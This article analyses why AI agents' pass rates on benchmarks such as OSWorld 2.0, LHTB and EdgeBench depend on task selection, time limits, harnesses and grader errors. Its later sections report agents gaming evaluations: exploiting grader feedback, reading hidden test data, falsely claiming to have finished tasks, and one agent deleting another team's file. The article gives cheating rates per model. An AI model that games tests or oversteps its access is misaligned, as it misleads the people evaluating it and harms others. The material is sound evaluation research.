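*OSWORLD 2.0* compares how long tasks take people with how hard they are for agents, counting a task as hard if the agents' average score is below 0.3. By that measure, 76.3% of tasks that take a person more than two hours were hard, as were 57.4% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours. Length clearly matters, but 44.4% of tasks under 30 minutes were also hard, often because the agent had to act on a moving screen or check an edited video, which are difficulties a better plan wouldn't remove.

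These difficulty ratings average five models, some of them weak, so they probably overstate how many short tasks the best agents fail. The number of steps agents took tracked the time humans needed more closely. Agents averaged between 301 and 450 steps on 18.9% of the tasks under 30 minutes and on 42.9% of those over two hours.

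## How much of a low pass rate comes from the benchmark

An agent's pass rate depends on its ability, but also on which tasks the benchmark's developers keep, when they stop a run, what help the harness gives and which results they count as correct. Some of these decisions lower scores and others raise them, so the same agent can score much higher on one benchmark than on another.

### Difficulty by design

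While building the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (LHTB), Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks, with 90 minutes per attempt, and adjusted the tasks until they were "challenging but still solvable in principle". Low scores were therefore partly a design goal, which is reasonable for a benchmark that compares strong models, but it means the average pass rate of 6.4% is not an estimate of how much terminal work agents can do.

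DeepSeek V4 Pro passed three of the 46 final tasks. Its pass rate on all 120 candidates could have been anywhere from 2.5%, if it failed all 74 tasks that the team dropped, to 64% (77 of 120), if it passed them all. Li and colleagues don't report how many candidates they dropped because they were too easy and how many because they were faulty, so the published results fit either extreme.

Tuning tasks against one model could also put that model at a disadvantage, since the developers may end up with tasks it is unusually bad at. The results show no obvious sign of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model used for the trial runs, has an almost exactly average pass rate and ties for fourth place among the 17 models. It might still have ranked higher if the team had used a different model.

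LHTB 2.0 allows a rough comparison with tasks from another process. Its 77 tasks include 24 that no model solved. According to Li and colleagues, 20 of these are in the group of 47 tasks that comes almost entirely from the first version (43% of that group), and only four are among the 30 reconstruction tasks (13%). The two groups involve different work, so the tuning may not explain the gap, but the mix of tasks clearly has a large effect on the overall pass rate. If the developers added another 30 reconstruction tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed the same share of them as it did of the first 30, its overall pass rate would rise from 48.1% to 57% with no change in the model.

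OSWorld 2.0's developers also filtered the draft tasks for complexity. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, then drafted workflows from online discussions and their own experience. Interviews with practitioners gave good candidates but cost too much to use widely. An ordinary week of office work would include many simpler jobs, and an agent that completes a fifth of OSWorld 2.0 could probably do a larger share of those.

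### What a time limit cuts off

Most failed runs on the first LHTB ended at the 90-minute limit. The three-hour runs on LHTB 2.0 give some idea of how many more tasks agents finish with extra time. Li and colleagues' timing analysis of 1,143 runs counted 189 solutions. Agents reached 58% of these solutions in the first hour, 21% in the second and 21% in the third. These shares can be used to estimate pass rates under shorter limits.

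| Time limit | Solutions | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 110 | 9.6% |
| 2 hours | about 149 | 13.1% |
| 3 hours | 189 | 16.5% |

The pass rate at 90 minutes would be between those in the first two rows, so doubling the limit to three hours added between 3.5 and 7 percentage points. That is a big improvement relative to such low scores, but more than 80% of the runs still failed. The third hour produced as many solutions as the second, so agents would probably have solved more tasks in a fourth.

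The time limit affects some models much more than others. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would rank ninth instead of fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would rank 13th instead of eighth. Hy4's steps take about six times as long as MiniMax M3's, so faster servers could raise its pass rate without any change to the model.

Comparing models after an equal number of steps removes the effect of server speed. Within 50 steps, GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, and no other model solved more than 10. But this comparison favors models that reason for longer before each action, and someone waiting for a result cares how long it takes.

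The stated time limit may not have applied equally to every model either. In the first LHTB, Li and colleagues list an average of 176 minutes per task for Tencent's Hy3, nearly twice the limit, while the other 16 models averaged 83. They don't explain the difference. Hy3 passed only one task, so any extra time doesn't seem to have helped much.

### Progress over 12 hours and longer

Much longer runs show how agents' progress slows. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, and gives an agent at least 12 hours for each. During a run, the agent can submit its work to a hidden grader and use the feedback to improve it. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, counting the best result so far on each task.

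| Model | After 2 hours | After 4 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 31.0 |

After two hours, each of the five models had reached 70% to 76% of its 12-hour score. A two-hour limit would have made them all look weaker but would not have changed their ranking.

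Zhu and colleagues found that the averages closely follow a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has worked and S(t) is its average score. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. For Claude Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 1 reproduce the published averages from 2 to 12 hours to within half a point. On that curve, doubling a 90-minute limit to three hours would add about seven points, raising the score from about 36 to 43, while doubling a 12-hour limit would add less than two.

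Their explanation is that finished parts of a task help an agent with the rest. For example, a working program makes later debugging possible. Progress is slow at the start, when the agent has little to build on, and slow near the end, when little remains to gain. They assume that x, the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, grows at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) on the logarithmic time scale, which gives the formula above.

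The fit is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. The forecasts are more convincing, because curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than a point. The same shape fitted longer runs, but the 72-hour curves cover only 18 tasks and two models.

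Extra time in one run also raises scores more than the same time split across separate attempts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 after a continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six fresh two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. A short time limit can therefore understate what an agent can do, even when it gets repeated attempts.

Long runs also depend more on the provider's service. GPT-5.4 had more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after six hours, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that these made its later scores noisier. They consider interruptions a fair part of the test because a deployed agent would face them too. But anyone measuring what the model itself can do has reason to repeat a run interrupted by an outage.

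Any fixed time limit will probably lower pass rates less as agents get faster. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, the gain over the first two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025).

### Differences between harnesses

*OSWORLD 2.0* has results for two models with and without batched tool calls.

| Model | Strict, single actions | Strict, batched | Partial, single actions | Partial, batched |
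|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 20.6% | 49.3% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 18.2% | 49.1% | 48.9% |

Batching gave Opus 4.8 about two more finished tasks out of 108 and Opus 4.7 about five more. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Opus 4.7's partial score didn't improve. Even so, the setting affects how far ahead one model appears to be. GPT-5.5, which always batches, scored 13.0%, and Opus 4.7 leads it by about one task with single actions and by more than five with batching.

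Other settings differed as well. The Claude models used Anthropic's own computer-use tool, while the others wrote code to control the mouse and keyboard. MiniMax M3 could write only half as much text at a time as the other models, and Qwen 3.7-Plus ran without extended reasoning. These two models' low scores may partly reflect these conditions.

The size of the context window can matter more than batching. Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. The larger window raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12 hours. In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 usually had the million-token window and GPT-5.5 had 256,000 tokens. Opus 4.8 led by 2.9 points, so the difference in context could account for its entire lead.

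Papers also sometimes describe a harness as shared when a few models used another one. In the first LHTB, GPT-5.3 Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex and the other models ran in Terminus 2. The LHTB 2.0 paper refers to a shared Terminus 2 agent in its conclusion but notes elsewhere that both Gemini models used a different harness. The recorded waiting time for those two averaged about one second per model call, compared with at least 11 seconds for every other model. Their harness either was far faster or measured time differently, so their timings are not comparable with the rest.

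The largest change to the harness in LHTB 2.0 may be that agents get feedback after falsely claiming to have finished a task. On tasks they never solved, GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 such claims and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17. Four slower models averaged between 3 and 14, so faster models generally had more chances to use the feedback.

Giving an agent several chances to finish a task can greatly raise its pass rate. If an agent had a 20% chance of being right each time it claimed to be finished, and the claims were independent, it would succeed within five claims 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Real claims are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement is likely to keep misunderstanding it. Li and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without the feedback, so the size of the effect on LHTB 2.0 is unknown. In LongCLI-Bench, giving Claude Opus 4.6 test results and further attempts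 more than tripled its pass rate, but it could see which tests had failed.

LHTB 2.0 therefore measures how often an agent finishes when a reliable checker rejects incomplete work. A software team with good tests can provide a similar checker, but an employee who asks an agent to file an expense claim usually can't.

### Correct work that graders reject

Dong and colleagues checked 150 failed runs from five older web and desktop benchmarks and concluded that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected acceptable work in 16 cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. Another five cases were unclear.

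| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One agent on WebArena correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader failed it. An OSWorld task called for the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery. The OSWorld runs used OSWorld-Verified, the repaired edition, so one round of repairs evidently left many errors in place. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and pages that required them to prove they were human.

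These verdicts required judgment too. Two models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the cases where the models disagreed. On those 104, the models' and groups' estimates of the wrong-verdict rate ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found eight cases of rejected work instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

If the same error rates applied to OSWorld 2.0, its best June score of 20.6% would rise to about 30% after crediting the wrongly rejected work and removing the broken tasks. But the rates probably don't transfer, partly because a smaller share of recorded failures will be wrong on a benchmark where agents succeed less often. Suppose a grader rejects one correct solution in ten. If agents solve 70 of 100 tasks, the grader will record 37 failures, and seven of them (19%) will be wrong. If they solve only 20,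 it will record 82 failures, and two of them (2.4%) will be wrong.

Hard benchmarks can still have faulty graders. Repairs to OSWorld 2.0 apparently raised an unchanged model's partial score by almost five points between July and September.

In LHTB 2.0, Li and colleagues fixed three configuration defects that had prevented scoring on tasks whose graders ran in a separate environment. They also found that old grading files remained from one check to the next and that hidden test data could reach the agent. An old file can make a score too low or too high, while leaked test data can only help the agent. They reran the affected attempts but don't report how many there were, so the share of the first version's low scores caused by these faults is unknown.

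The paper is also missing ten results. Fifteen models on 77 tasks should give 1,155 runs, but it reports scores for 1,145. Counting the missing runs as failures hardly changes the overall pass rate, but it could noticeably lower one model's rate if most of them were its runs.

### Credit that agents don't earn

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit could only find reasons to raise a score. Agents also pass tasks through shortcuts the developers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported such behavior in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warned that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the task or its environment. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models in AISI's cybersecurity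 tests.

Cheating can greatly inflate a pass rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and reviewed every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% not counting passes that involved cheating. Explicit rules against cheating made it much less common but didn't eliminate it.

That rate is far higher than some earlier audits found. Kouremetis mentions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The models and methods differed, and NIST warned that its review tool could have missed cases, so the low count doesn't necessarily mean that agents rarely cheat.

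Undeserved credit can also turn a poor result on one task into an almost perfect one. While developing EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent score 1.000 on a physics task by exploiting the grader's feedback, whereas the best solution that modeled the physics scored 0.165. On a programming task, a shortcut scored 0.980 and the best legitimate solution scored 0.121. The team changed or removed the affected tasks before publishing its results.

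Luck can have a similar effect when a benchmark keeps the best of many submissions. In an early version of one EdgeBench game, an agent made 311 submissions with an average score of 484 and a best score of 1,501. Someone who used that agent once would probably get a score closer to the average.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated. The table includes eight of the models. The figures for Grok 4.7 and the two Claude models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

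| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These percentages can't simply be subtracted from a pass rate. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary they should respect or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent made space in a shared storage area by deleting a file that another team was using, which wouldn't necessarily raise a score on LHTB or OSWorld 2.0.

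The cheating rates are more useful for deciding which models' passes to check first. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 15 tasks on LHTB 2.0, which ties it for fourth place. Li and colleagues searched the successful runs for access to hidden files, so they should already have caught at least one kind of cheating. One model's cheating rate is weak evidence of the rates for other models from the same developer, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

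Some shortcuts are harder to classify. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and APIs. Many users would accept a correct result produced this way, but *OSWORLD 2.0* presents the benchmark mainly as a test of how well agents use the graphical interface, and a finished task is weak evidence of that skill if the agent barely used the interface.

### What to publish with a pass rate

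Dong and colleagues recommend that developers version tasks, environments and graders together, and that they disclose the software around the model. They also recommend that developers publish graders' error rates and complete trajectories, including screenshots and timestamps.

| Part of the evaluation | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The release, the number of candidates, the reasons for dropping any, and the models used to adjust difficulty |
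| Limit | The maximum minutes, steps and tokens, and the pass rate at several shorter limits |
| Harness | Its name and version, the context window, the reasoning setting, batching, and any feedback after a false claim of completion |
| Score | The pass threshold, the number of runs per task, how they were combined, and the treatment of missing runs |
| Grader | The share of wrong verdicts among both passes and failures, with the number of runs checked |
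| Shortcuts | The rules for internet access, the methods that were forbidden, and the number of passes removed for cheating |

With error rates for both kinds of verdict, readers can correct a pass rate themselves. If P is the published rate, a is the share of passes that the agent didn't deserve and b is the share of failures that should have been passes, then:

corrected pass rate = P(1 − a) + (1 − P)b

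If the published pass rate is 20%, but 10% of the passes are undeserved and 5% of the failures should have been passes, the corrected rate is 22%. The wrongly marked failures change the rate more, even though the error rate among failures is half as high, because there are four times as many failures as passes.

A small audit leaves such a correction very uncertain. If reviewers check 50 failures and find no mistakes, nearly 6% of all failures could still be successful runs that were marked wrong. At a published pass rate of 20%, counting those runs as passes would raise the rate by almost five percentage points.
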